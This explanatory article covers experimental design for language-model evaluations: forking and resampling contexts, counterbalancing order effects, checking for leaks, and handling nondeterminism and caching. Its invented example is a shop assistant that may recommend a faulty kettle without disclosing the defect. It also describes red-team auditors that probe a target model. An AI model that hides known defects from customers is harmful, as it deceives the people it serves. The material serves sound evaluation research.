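# Forking and resampling a language model's context to control for order effects

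## What does it mean to fork or resample a model's context?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its context is all the text it receives before producing its next output, including instructions and earlier turns of a conversation. To fork a context is to continue the same text in two or more separate branches, none of which includes what was added in the others. To resample is to draw a new output from the same context. Researchers use these operations when they want to measure a model twice and suspect that the first measurement will change the second. For example, a researcher can delete a questionnaire about honesty from the context and continue from the text that came before it. This returns the model to its earlier state, apart from any hidden state that some services keep, whereas a person can't be returned to the moment before reading the questionnaire.

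### From a context to an answer

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives a simplified example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A separate routine, the sampler, draws one token according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", the program adds "all" to the end of the context, and the model computes a new distribution from the longer text, in which the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. This repeats until the sampler draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

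So the probability of a whole answer is a product of many such steps. For an answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ,

P(answer | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | context, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Each factor depends on everything to its left. The model therefore conditions on its own earlier words just as it does on the user's words and the operator's instructions, both within a sentence and across turns of a conversation.

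How much the answers vary depends partly on a setting, the temperature τ. The program divides each score u by τ before it applies softmax, so that token i gets the probability

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

A temperature of τ = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A temperature of 10 makes the four words nearly equally probable. The low extreme is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same context should in principle give the same string every time. A researcher who used greedy decoding to remove the variation would see "all" on every run and could not tell from that output that the model had put more than half of its probability on other words.

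Forking or resampling a context doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes only the context and the network's activations, which are the intermediate values it computes to produce an output. If a model behaves differently after ten questions than it did before them, the likely cause is the text of those questions and answers.

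### Calls, prefixes and branches

Most experiments reach a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A plain API call keeps nothing from earlier calls, although a chat window makes the model seem to remember the conversation. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer guide for Claude, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the caller sends the full history each time. The assistant's earlier turns do not have to come from Claude, so the caller can write some of them herself. OpenAI likewise describes its text-generation requests as "independent and stateless" unless the caller supplies the earlier messages.

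Both companies also offer ways to avoid resending the whole conversation. Anthropic has a beta feature that stores a thread on its servers, so later requests contain only the new messages. OpenAI lets a caller name an earlier response and continue from it, though it still bills every earlier token in the chain as input. With either feature, the model still needs the old text to continue the conversation, but the company supplies it instead of the caller.

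A conversation is therefore a list of messages that grows by resubmission, and a list is easy to split:

```
prefix   = [instructions, greeting, reply]
branch A = prefix + [question X]  ->  answer A
branch B = prefix + [question Y]  ->  answer B1
branch B = prefix + [question Y]  ->  answer B2
```

The first line is the prefix, the part of the context that the branches share. The second and third lines fork it. Branch B contains neither question X nor answer A, so neither can influence answer B1. The fourth line resamples branch B. The context is identical, but the sampler draws again, so answer B2 may differ from B1. Before each new line, the researcher resets the context by dropping everything after a chosen point, which in the sketch is the end of the prefix. She can also reset to an empty context, but that removes the instructions too, so the model gives its next answer in a different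 situation.

*Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) states the same idea formally. It defines the state of a conversation as an ordered sequence of messages, a checkpoint as a frozen copy of that sequence, and a branch as the checkpoint's sequence followed by new messages. The paper's tool is meant for practical situations, such as when a programmer who has spent twelve turns on speeding up a Python program wants to ask about rewriting part of it in another language without the digression affecting later advice about Python. The tool is also useful for experiments because it computes each checkpoint's identifier from the messages themselves. Identical histories therefore get identical identifiers, and a researcher can verify that two branches began from the same messages.

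### Why draw more than once?

A single answer is one draw from a distribution and can be unrepresentative of it. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues argue that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, one such text is inadequate evidence about what caused its decision. They instead keep the first part of the reasoning fixed as a prefix and regenerate everything after it, in some experiments 100 times from each sentence.

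In one case, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small model whose weights anyone can download, whether to invite a job candidate to an interview, and ran each prompt 100 times. They then picked eight prompts on which the answers varied. On these, the model said yes 46.3% of the time on average, though because of how the prompts were picked, this figure does not describe the model's decisions in general. Anyone who had run one of these prompts only once would have seen a clear yes or no, with no sign that the next run could easily go the other way.

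Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, combined forking with resampling. They distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is those weights with a particular text in the context. For a given case, such as whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf, they had a model reason about the question several times, without telling it to settle on a number. They then used each reasoning text as a prefix and sampled several separate answers about how probable the event was. They did this with two models in three subject areas, collecting 750 answers per model in each area.

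Answers that followed the same reasoning text were more alike than answers that followed different texts. The choice of reasoning text typically accounted for about half of the variation within a case, and the other half appeared among answers drawn from the same text. If Smolin and Wilder had drawn only one answer per text, they could not have separated these two sources of variation, because any two answers would have come from different texts.

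### The shop assistant and the kettle

In an invented example that resembles many real experiments, a model works as an assistant for a household appliance shop. The prefix contains the shop's instructions and product records. A researcher wants to know how much the model cares about being open with customers and whether it acts accordingly, so she takes two measurements.

The first is an elicitation, in which she asks the model to state or rate its values. Here the model rates, from 1 to 7, how important it is to tell customers about known defects. The second is a behavioral test, a task that shows whether the model acts on the same value. In this case, a customer asks about a kettle whose record shows a fault, and the outcome is whether the model discloses the fault in its reply. If the model answered 7 and then recommended the kettle without mentioning the fault, the researcher would have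 learned that the rating is a bad guide to how the model acts with customers.

Now suppose she asks for the rating first, receives a 7, and then asks the customer's question in the same conversation. The model mentions the fault, which appears consistent with its rating. However, the context already contains a question about known defects and the model's own statement that disclosing them matters a great deal, which an ordinary customer's conversation would not. The model may have disclosed the fault because it usually does, or because the rating question had just brought up defects, and she can't tell which from this one conversation. Asking about the kettle first prevents the rating question from affecting the disclosure, but the kettle exchange may then affect the rating. A model that has just recommended a faulty product might rate openness lower than it otherwise would, or higher.

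Carryover is the change that an earlier measurement causes in a later one, and it occurs in language models. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote either "Yes" or "No" into the context as a model's own answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport. Armstrong found that in 22 open-weight models, this word shifted the answer to a different question about the same thing.

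The kettle problem resembles one found in real experiments. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions, along with tasks that measured behavior such as risk-taking or the tendency to agree with the user. The questionnaire and the task shared one conversation in some runs and came in separate calls in others. The questionnaires did not mention that a task would follow, and the tasks did not refer back to the questionnaires. Even so, the researchers found that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it, so that its self-report or behavior moves toward the policy. If the same holds for the shop assistant, asking it about disclosure may be enough to make it disclose something.

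### Order effects and counterbalancing

Experimental psychologists have long had names for this problem, which arises whenever the same participant goes through more than one condition. In the textbook chapter *Experimental Design*, Hars (2025) describes people judging the guilt of two defendants, one attractive and one average-looking. The average-looking defendant may be judged more harshly just after the attractive one. If the attractive defendant always comes first, nobody can tell whether the harsher judgment is due to the second defendant's looks or to being judged second.

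An order effect is a difference in results that depends on which measurement came first. Hars counts carryover as one type of order effect, but for models it helps to use "order effect" for the pattern in the results and "carryover" for the change that produces it. In the kettle example, an order effect would be a higher rate of disclosure in conversations that open with the rating than in those that open with the customer. The carryover would be whatever the rating did to the model's reply.

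The usual defense is counterbalancing, in which the researcher uses each order equally often and, in human studies, assigns participants to the orders at random. Hars describes two benefits. The order no longer coincides with the comparison of interest, so its effect cannot be mistaken for a difference between the defendants. The researcher can also analyze each order separately to see whether the order mattered. In the shop, she might run 100 conversations, 50 with the rating first and 50 with the customer first. The carryover would remain in each half, but she could notice it by comparing the two.

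Carryover needs a route from one measurement to the next, and for a model the obvious route is the context. *Experimental Design 101*, geniie-lab's teaching notes on experiments with search models, sorts evaluations by whether the earlier history stays in the model's input. If it stays, carryover is possible, as when one person goes through several conditions. If every call begins with a fresh context, each response is independent of the earlier ones, as when every condition gets its own group of people. *Experimental Design 101* also cautions that these are analogies and that a model is not a human subject. The difference helps the researcher in some ways. In a counterbalanced study of people, different people take each order, so she has to rely on the two groups being alike on average. With the shop assistant, she can start both orders from the same prefix and repeat each as often as her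 budget allows.

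## How do the elicitation-first, behavior-first and isolated arms work together?

To find out how much one measurement changes another, a researcher has to take the later measurement both with and without the earlier one. For the shop assistant, she needs its replies about the kettle with and without a rating question beforehand, and its ratings with and without a kettle conversation beforehand. She gets these from three arms, all forked from the same prefix. In the elicitation-first arm, the model gives its rating and then answers the customer. The behavior-first arm reverses this order. The isolated arm has two separate branches, one where the model only gives its rating and one where it only answers the customer.

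### Running the arms

The researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Fix the prefix and store it. For the shop, it contains the instructions, the product records and any opening turns. She also records the model version, the temperature and the other settings, which must be the same in every arm.
2. Fork the prefix into four branches: the rating alone, the kettle alone, the rating followed by the kettle, and the kettle followed by the rating.
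3. Put the planned runs of all four branches into one list and shuffle it, instead of finishing one arm before starting the next.
4. Resample each branch many times. Every run goes back to the stored prefix, so in the two ordered arms the model gives a new first answer each time as well as a new second one.
5. Score the outputs without knowing which arm they came from.

Storing and forking the prefix is mostly bookkeeping. To study how models behave after a user has talked them into a wrong answer, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026, *Knowledge After Collapse*) saved the exact text of each conversation at the point where the model first accepted the false answer, and began every later test from that text. Ready-made software can do the copying. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, has a fork function that gives each branch its own copy of the conversation and its own data store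 (UK AISI, *inspect_ai.solver*).

Shuffling matters because a hosted model may not perform equally well all week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for about three months. The average score rose and fell in daily and weekly cycles, which explained about 20% of its variation and spanned about 14% of the scoring scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect server load is the cause, but they did not test this. If the shop researcher ran the isolated arm on Sunday night and the elicitation-first arm on Monday morning, she could mistake a similar swing for carryover.

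Using a baseline from an earlier study carries a similar risk. When Dutta and colleagues reran 46 of their saved conversations with corrected settings, the small model Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 questions correctly, up from 7 in the original run.

In the ordered arms, generating one rating and sampling the kettle reply a hundred times after it would save money, but it would measure the model's disclosure rate after that particular rating, not its rate averaged over the ratings it might give. Suppose the model gives a 7 in 55% of runs and a 5 in the other 45%, and that it discloses the fault 87% of the time after a 7 and 67% of the time after a 5. Over many complete runs, it would disclose the fault in 0.55 × 87% + 0.45 × 67% = 78% of them. A researcher who happened to draw a 7 and kept reusing it would get 87%.

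### Carryover in each direction

Let h be the prefix, E the rating, and B the behavior, which is 1 if the model discloses the fault and 0 if it does not. The four branches then measure four quantities:

- E | h is the rating, given only the prefix.
- B | h is the behavior, given only the prefix.
- B | h, E is the behavior, given the prefix and a completed elicitation, meaning both the rating question and the model's answer.
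- E | h, B is the rating, given the prefix and a completed behavioral test.

The forward carryover, C_B, is the change that the elicitation causes in the behavior. The backward carryover, C_E, is the change that the behavioral test causes in the rating:

C_B = mean(B | h, E) − mean(B | h)

C_E = mean(E | h, B) − mean(E | h)

Suppose the shop researcher gets these results:

| Arm | Mean rating | Disclosure rate |
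|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 6.1 | 62% |
| Elicitation-first | 6.1 (measured first) | 78% (measured second) |
| Behavior-first | 5.6 (measured second) | 62% (measured first) |

C_B is 78% − 62% = +16 percentage points, and C_E is 5.6 − 6.1 = −0.5 points on the seven-point scale. If these differences are larger than sampling noise, asking for the rating made the model more likely to disclose the fault, and dealing with the customer lowered its rating. The differences are in different units, so she can't compare them to tell which direction has the stronger carryover. To find out what caused the carryover, she would need extra arms that vary the content of the earlier turn.

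The two carryovers may have opposite signs, as they sometimes do in surveys of people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked half of the respondents about Bill Clinton's honesty first and the other half about Al Gore's. Clinton's rating rose from 50% when he came first to 57% when he came second, while Gore's fell from 68% to 60%. Armstrong also asked models every pair of questions in both orders and measured the shift separately for each order.

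Either ordered arm could mislead the researcher if she ran it alone. With only the elicitation-first arm, she might tell the shop that 78% of its customers will hear about the fault, when the rate for ordinary customers is 62%. With only the behavior-first arm, she could not tell whether 5.6 is the model's usual rating.

The isolated arm gives the best estimate of what the model does when nobody has just measured it, but it can't reveal carryover. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used isolated measurements throughout, with a fresh conversation for each questionnaire item, so its results can't show how much the answers would have affected one another in a single conversation.

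A researcher who cares about only one direction can leave out one of the two ordered arms. *Outraged AI* (2025) tested whether reporting emotions changes how models punish unfairness. The researchers gave the models the same 60 decisions with and without a request to report their emotions, which is the kind of comparison C_B requires. To estimate C_E as well, they would have needed emotion reports both with and without earlier punishment decisions.

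### Checking for leaks

In the table, the mean rating is 6.1 in both the isolated and elicitation-first arms, and the disclosure rate is 62% in both the isolated and behavior-first arms. These matches are expected, because when the model gives its rating in the elicitation-first arm, its context contains only the prefix and the rating question, as in the isolated arm. The researcher adds the customer's message later, so it can't affect the rating. Apart from sampling noise, the first measurement in each ordered arm should therefore have the same distribution as the isolated measurement. For the ratings, this means the same proportions of 5s, 6s and 7s as well as the same mean.

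If the distributions differ by more than noise, the arms are not as alike as the researcher thought, and information about the second task may have leaked into the first. For example, she might have worried about the abrupt change of subject and told the model in both ordered arms that it would rate a value and also help a customer. The model would then give its rating with a customer already mentioned in its context, and the mean might be 6.5 instead of 6.1. A required output format with fields for both answers could have the same effect, as could a tool she provides only in the arms with a kettle task.

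If the distributions match, the first measurements in the ordered arms supply the same baselines as the isolated arm, but the researcher needs the isolated arm to know whether they match. Kang defines an order effect using only the two orders, as the rate of "yes" answers when a question comes second minus the rate when it comes first. Without a leak, this difference equals the carryover. But suppose the announcement raised the first rating to 6.5 and the rating after the kettle conversation stayed at 5.6. The researcher would calculate a backward carryover of −0.9 and could not tell from the two ordered arms that part of it came from the announcement. She could tell by comparing the first rating with the isolated arm's mean, which would still be 6.1.

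Kocielnik and colleagues reported a similar check. In their shared conversations, the questionnaire came before the task, so its answers should not have depended on whether a task followed. They correlated these answers with those from separate conversations with the same temperature, random seed and instructions. The correlation was 0.81 for honesty but only 0.23 for risk-taking in a card game.

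It's better to check for a leak by comparing the distributions directly than by relying on the correlation. Sampling noise alone can produce the low correlation if a model's answers hardly differ from one setting to another. An announcement that raised every rating by half a point would leave the correlation unchanged, so a high correlation would not rule out a leak.

Even then, the check can't detect a problem that all the arms share. If the shop's instructions include a sentence saying that the company is testing its assistant's honesty, every branch contains that sentence. The baselines will match but may still be a poor guide to how the assistant treats customers in a shop whose instructions don't mention a test. The researcher has to find such a problem by reading the prefix.

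### Keeping the measurements identical

The arms should differ only in whether the other measurement takes place and in which order, because any other difference becomes part of C_B or C_E. This is hard to achieve. In Dutta and colleagues' study, after Llama 3.2 3B had accepted a false answer, it later answered correctly in 8% of cases with that conversation still in its context, compared with 89% in a fresh context. But the two prompts were also worded differently, and the fresh one told the model to answer independently from its own knowledge. The 81-point gap therefore combined the effect of the conversation with the effect of the wording.

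They then repeated the comparison on 46 saved conversations with the same final question and random seed. Llama answered 16 questions correctly with the full conversation and 41 in a fresh context. When they kept only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment, it answered 42 correctly. So the history seems to matter a great deal for this model. They tested the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same way and found no statistically significant difference between the full and the neutral history after correcting for multiple tests.

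Keeping the wording the same is harder when the behavioral test has several turns. If the customer's second message responds to the assistant's first reply, different replies will lead to different customer messages in each arm. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, avoided this by recording the user's messages once and replaying them. They changed only the model's earlier replies, replacing each with "Acknowledged", and scored the final answer with the same evaluator as before. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fixed script leaves out whatever a real user would have done differently after reading the changed replies.

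The answer options need the same care. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied the stated and revealed preferences of 24 models. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values should take priority, and revealed preferences by having the models choose between two actions in 3,000 moral dilemmas. Each method gave a ranking of 16 values. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

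When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the correlation varied widely between models. Allowing "equal" and "depends" as answers to the stated questions raised the correlation substantially, for example from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Allowing them in the dilemmas as well lowered it to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings, so the new options changed which comparisons counted. In the stated questions this removed weak preferences, but in the dilemmas many models were neutral so often that few choices remained to rank. Similarly, if the shop researcher offered "it depends" next to the seven ratings in only one arm, the mean rating could change without any carryover.

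The scorer can also introduce a difference. Many researchers use a second model as a judge, and a judge that reads the whole conversation will see whether a rating question came first. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had six models grade identical answers with and without seeing the opinions that the answering model had read first. On questions about common misconceptions, one judge gave higher grades when those opinions were all correct and lower ones when they were all wrong. Four judges shifted in the opposite direction, and one hardly shifted. The researchers compare hiding the opinions from the judge to blinding in clinical trials, where the people who assess patients often don't know which treatment each patient received.

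In the kettle example, the judge should therefore see the customer's message, the assistant's reply and the product record, but not the rating. The judge needs the record to know what the fault is. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, judges gave answers known to be correct a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 97.5% of cases when they had an answer key, but in only 73.3% without one. Hiding the rating may not be enough if the reply refers to it, for example with "as I said, openness is important".

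A fixed scoring rule doesn't take the arm into account, but it can still be less accurate in one arm than in another. Dutta and colleagues' strict grader marked as wrong 8 of the 62 answers that a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave in fresh contexts. Three of those 8 stated the correct answer, but in a full sentence, and the grader accepted only a name. A model that has just answered a rating question with a single digit might write a shorter reply to the customer, and a rule that searches for certain phrases could then miss a disclosure. The researcher can check for this by reading a sample of replies from each arm, with the labels removed, and comparing her own scores with the rule's.

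## When do two branches really start from the same state?

Two branches that start from the same list of messages start from the same visible text, but the model's reply can also depend on things outside the list. This is especially true of agents, which are models that use tools and take several steps on their own. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write an agent's state as

S = (G, C, M, Tools, E),

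where G is the user's goal, C the conversation so far, M any memory or retrieved documents, Tools the available tools, and E the environment, such as files, databases and the clock. Copying the messages restores C and any goal stated in it. The rest can still differ, and so can the software that runs the model. Any such difference between arms can pass for carryover.

### What the message list leaves out

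A chat template turns a list of messages into one string for the model, with markers that show where each turn starts and whose it is. A different version of the template can produce a different string from the same list. Kang used one template for every conversation and saved its hash, a short code computed from the template's text, to show that it never changed. Kang also gave each question its own turn. Putting the first question and answer in the same user message as the second question would have kept the words but changed the markers around them, which can change the probabilities of the answers.

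Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari compute checkpoint identifiers from each message's role, text and metadata, so matching identifiers don't prove that the templates or tool lists match. A researcher who runs the model on her own machine can hash the finished prompt string instead. On a hosted service she usually can't see that string, but she can at least check that the provider reports the same number of input tokens for both branches.

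Software often assembles the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, anew for each request. Suppose the shop's software inserts today's date, and the kettle's record lists a recall starting on 1 December. The model would then have different reasons to mention the fault in a branch that runs just before midnight on 30 November and in one that runs just after.

Memory features cause a similar problem. In the agent system described in Letta's *Fork Conversation*, a fork keeps the earlier messages but gets a new system message built from the latest memory. If an earlier branch saved the note "this customer worries about defects", later forks could begin with that note in their instructions.

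A hosted model's weights may also change from one week to the next under the same name. If the provider offers names tied to a fixed version, the researcher should use one. Otherwise, shuffling the order of the runs at least spreads the effect of any change across all the arms.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and a provider may hide this text from the caller or drop it from the context at the next turn. In the elicitation-first arm, the model might reason that a shop must always disclose defects and then answer "7". If the provider keeps the reasoning, it is still in the context when the customer writes. If the researcher later rebuilds the conversation from the visible text, the context contains only the 7, though the transcript looks the same to her. Kang turned reasoning off, so the model's entire turn was a single answer token. A researcher who leaves it on should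 find out what the provider does with it and treat it the same way in every arm.

Stored tool results are easier to handle. If the prefix includes the result of looking up the kettle, she should reuse that result in every branch, because a new lookup might return a changed record. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing retrieved documents, memory, tool lists and policies in the same way.

### Restoring the environment

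So far the shop assistant has only read the product record. Suppose it can also edit the record, and in the first of 100 runs it adds the note "customers must be warned about this fault". Each of the other 99 runs starts from a clean copy of the conversation, but when the assistant looks up the kettle, it finds the note. Those runs would then measure how often the assistant discloses the fault after reading an instruction to disclose it.

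To prevent this, the researcher has to save a copy of the files and databases, called a snapshot, and start each run from a fresh copy of it. Restoring a snapshot can't undo some effects, such as an email the assistant has already sent. Hydari and Iqbal suggest replacing outside services with imitations or recorded responses.

Current tools differ in how much they restore. Inspect's fork function copies the conversation and the data store. Inspect also has a separate checkpoint feature. According to AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, a checkpoint saves the agent's messages, the data store and chosen folders in the sandbox, the isolated computer environment where the agent works. By default, the only sandbox folder it saves is the user's home directory. It does not save running programs or effects outside the sandbox, so a database server that was running would have to be restarted. AISI built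 the feature to continue a long evaluation after a crash, not to start several branches from one point.

OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a fork function that copies the conversation's events, the agent's configuration and metadata about its workspace. Its developers suggest forking to change one variable and compare the outcomes, but copying the metadata does not copy the files, so a researcher should check whether two forks write to the same folder. In Sculptor, a coding tool from Imbue, a fork also copies the agent's code into a new Git branch and starts a new container. This suits an experiment better, though a database outside the container would still need its own snapshot.

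In Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic developed and then handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs, one model (the auditor) plays the user and tries to bring out some behavior in another model (the target). *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point. This removes the abandoned branch from the target's context but not from the auditor's, so the two branches start from the same state only for the target.

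An auditor that has seen the first branch can try a softer approach after a refusal, which is useful for finding bad behavior. But the first branch then affects how the auditor words its messages in the second. In the kettle experiment, an auditor that had just received an evasive reply might have the next customer ask about faults directly. The auditor also makes up the tool results, so there are no real files to restore, but it could invent different product records in the two branches. To measure carryover, the researcher would need to fix both the customer's messages and the tool results in advance.

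Some designs require the researcher to write the model's earlier answers herself, which Anthropic's interface, for example, allows. Prefilling is a separate feature that lets her write the opening words of the model's next reply, and she can't assume every model supports it. Anthropic included prefilling among the auditor's actions when it released Petri, but Meridian Labs now leaves it off by default.

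A turn that she writes also lacks the reasoning that the model would have produced before a real answer, and she may be unable to add it. AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix for runs on some Claude models that failed with "Invalid signature in thinking block" when an agent's tools changed, which suggests that the interface checks where reasoning came from. If so, she couldn't write the reasoning herself, and she might not be able to reuse the model's own reasoning in a branch with different tools.

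### Why temperature zero can give different answers

A server may return different answers to two requests that contain the same string, even at temperature zero. This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so the sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100.4 to 100, so adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but the order still affects the last ones.

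A language model computes its scores from many such sums. To use its hardware fully, a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, may split up the sums differently for different batch sizes. The last digits of a score can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. If two tokens are nearly tied, those digits can change which one the model picks, and that token then affects everything it writes afterwards.

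Horace He and colleagues traced the problem to batch size in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post on Thinking Machines' research blog, *Connectionism*. They ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, a figure repeated in Morph's 2026 piece of the same title. They explain that batch size varies unpredictably with server load, and that this affects CPUs as well as GPUs (quoted in Willison, 2025). When they used kernels that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical.

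The fix makes a server slower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that throughput fell by about 61.5% with the first version and by about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, improved it. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer forced its whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56%. Faster methods have followed. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shapes of the batches instead of replacing the kernels, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels.

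Serving programs now offer deterministic modes, but these don't work equally well for every model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call a system deterministic if the same prompt, settings and initial sampler state always give the same scores, down to the last bit, regardless of what else the server is doing. They tested this by varying the batch, how the server divided the prompt, and whether it reused earlier computation.

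On Llama 3.1 8B, the serving program vLLM gave identical scores in 177 of 296 batch comparisons in its default mode and in all 296 in its batch-invariant mode. On Gemma 3 4B, the batch-invariant mode with the same attention software gave identical scores in only 193 of 296. A difference in the last bit of a score counts as a mismatch but need not change the chosen token, so these counts don't measure how often answers changed. Qin and colleagues' own engine gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

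Kang found a batching problem while studying question order. Kang had drawn 200 pairs of answers for each of six combinations of question pair, order and prompt, in batches of 64, to check that the probabilities read from the model agreed with the answers it generated. In a later audit on newer software, generating one sequence at a time agreed with the model's computed probabilities for a fixed input, but larger batches distorted the output. Kang reran all six checks at batch size one, and every verdict stayed the same.

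The study's main measurements were not at risk from batching, because Kang had computed each one from a single sequence. The rerun is reassuring about that study, but six pass-or-fail checks on one small model can't show that batching is harmless elsewhere.

### Reusing the prefix

Forked branches share a prefix, which a server can process just once by using prefix caching. For each token, the model computes intermediate numbers, called keys and values, that it reuses when processing later tokens. These depend only on that token and the text before it, so all branches with the same prefix can use the same ones. The server stores them and computes new ones only from the point where a branch diverges.

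If the shop's prefix is 2,000 tokens long and the researcher runs four branches 100 times each, the server processes 800,000 prefix tokens without caching, but perhaps only 2,000 with it. In *Second Thought*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this saving to fork four extra lines of reasoning from an agent's conversation while the agent waited for a tool.

Caching can change a model's output, although it is supposed to change only the speed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran 80 tool-use tasks twice with caching and twice without it, in ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. All runs used temperature zero, a fixed seed and one request at a time. Without caching, the repeated runs matched in every token. Turning caching on changed the course of between 36% and 91% of the tasks, depending on the combination. Repeating the cached runs changed the course of between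 9% and 78% of the tasks.

The repeated runs differed because earlier requests had left different material in the cache. In llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, most of the variation came from a second cache that is on by default. With one compressed model, 31 of 80 tasks changed on a repeat with this cache on, and 1 of 80 with it off. When the researchers restored the cache before each request, the cached runs matched one another exactly, but their outputs still often differed from those of the uncached runs.

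Most of the tokens that changed were close calls between the two most probable candidates. In the same compressed model, caching changed the chosen token in 19 of the 42 places where the top candidate was less than about 10% more probable than the second. It changed none of the 8,038 tokens where the top candidate was more than about 20 times as probable as the second. A long reply to a customer may well contain a close call, so caching can change its wording even when the model is nearly certain to disclose the fault.

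The changes also had no clear direction. On 500 math problems, caching changed whether 12 answers were correct, and the total correct rose from 453 to 459, which could easily be chance.

Such small numerical shifts probably matter little in an experiment that samples at an ordinary temperature, provided they affect all the arms alike. They matter more if the researcher uses greedy decoding, or gives two branches the same random numbers to compare them output by output. With an open-weight model, she can turn caching off and run one sequence at a time, though this takes more computation. Kang took this approach for the main measurements, sharing no cache between branches.

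### Testing two identical arms

On a hosted service, the researcher can't inspect most of these possible differences one by one, but she can test for their combined effect. She forks the prefix into two arms that should be identical and checks that their results differ no more than chance allows. For the kettle question, she could do it as follows:

1. Build arms A and B separately, with the same code that builds the real arms, so that each has its own branch, settings and copy of the files. Both contain only the prefix and the customer's question.
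2. Shuffle their runs together with those of the real arms.
3. Score the replies without knowing the arm, and compare the disclosure rates.
4. Also run a block of A before all the other runs and a block of B after them, and compare those two blocks.

Building the arms separately matters because if the experimenter randomly labeled runs of one branch A or B, the test would not detect any fault in how her code makes a second branch.

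The last step checks for leaks that shuffling can hide. If an early run has altered the product record, later runs in both A and B will read the altered record, and the two arms will agree. Comparing the blocks at the start and end could reveal the change. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, running other work between two repeats raised the share of changed tasks from 39% to 78% with llama.cpp's second cache on. A difference between the blocks could also come from a daily swing in the service's performance, so the researcher should restore the files and repeat the comparison before attributing the difference to the record.

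With 100 runs in each arm, chance alone commonly produces a gap of several percentage points. If A disclosed the fault in 62% of runs and B in 85%, she should find the cause before she interprets a carryover of 16 points. A smaller gap would not prove that the arms are identical, because 100 runs per arm are too few to detect a difference of two or three points.

If she runs an open-weight model herself, she can use a stricter version. With greedy decoding, caching off and one request at a time, A and B should match token for token. If they don't, she can compare the two input strings first, then the tool results, then the software settings.

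## How can an order effect be told from sampling noise?

To decide whether a gap between two arms is an order effect, a researcher needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. That depends on what makes her results vary.

### Variation between scenarios and between resamples

Suppose she tests the shop assistant in many scenarios, each with a different product, fault and customer. Her results will vary partly because the assistant discloses some faults more readily than others, and partly because it can reply differently each time she resamples the same context. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates these two sources with the law of total variance. For a score A that depends on a question x and on the random draw ε of an answer,

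Var(A) = Var_x(E_ε[A]) + E_x(Var_ε[A]).

The first term on the right is the variance between questions, or how much their average scores differ. The second is the variance between resamples of one question, averaged over all questions. For example, if the assistant discloses a kettle's fault in 90% of runs and a toaster's in 30%, the variance between the products is 0.09 and the average variance between resamples is 0.15. These add up to 0.24, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with an overall rate of 60%.

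Wang applies the law mainly to the difference between two models' scores on the same question. Taking this difference removes whatever makes the question hard for both models. In these paired comparisons, Wang found that the noise from resampling usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question can make a comparison much more precise.

Wang gives the example of models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. When two models' overall scores are compared, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) is 6 percentage points, so a gap must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the scores by problem lowers the standard error to 4 points. Also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to 1 or 2 points, which makes gaps of 2 to 4 points detectable.

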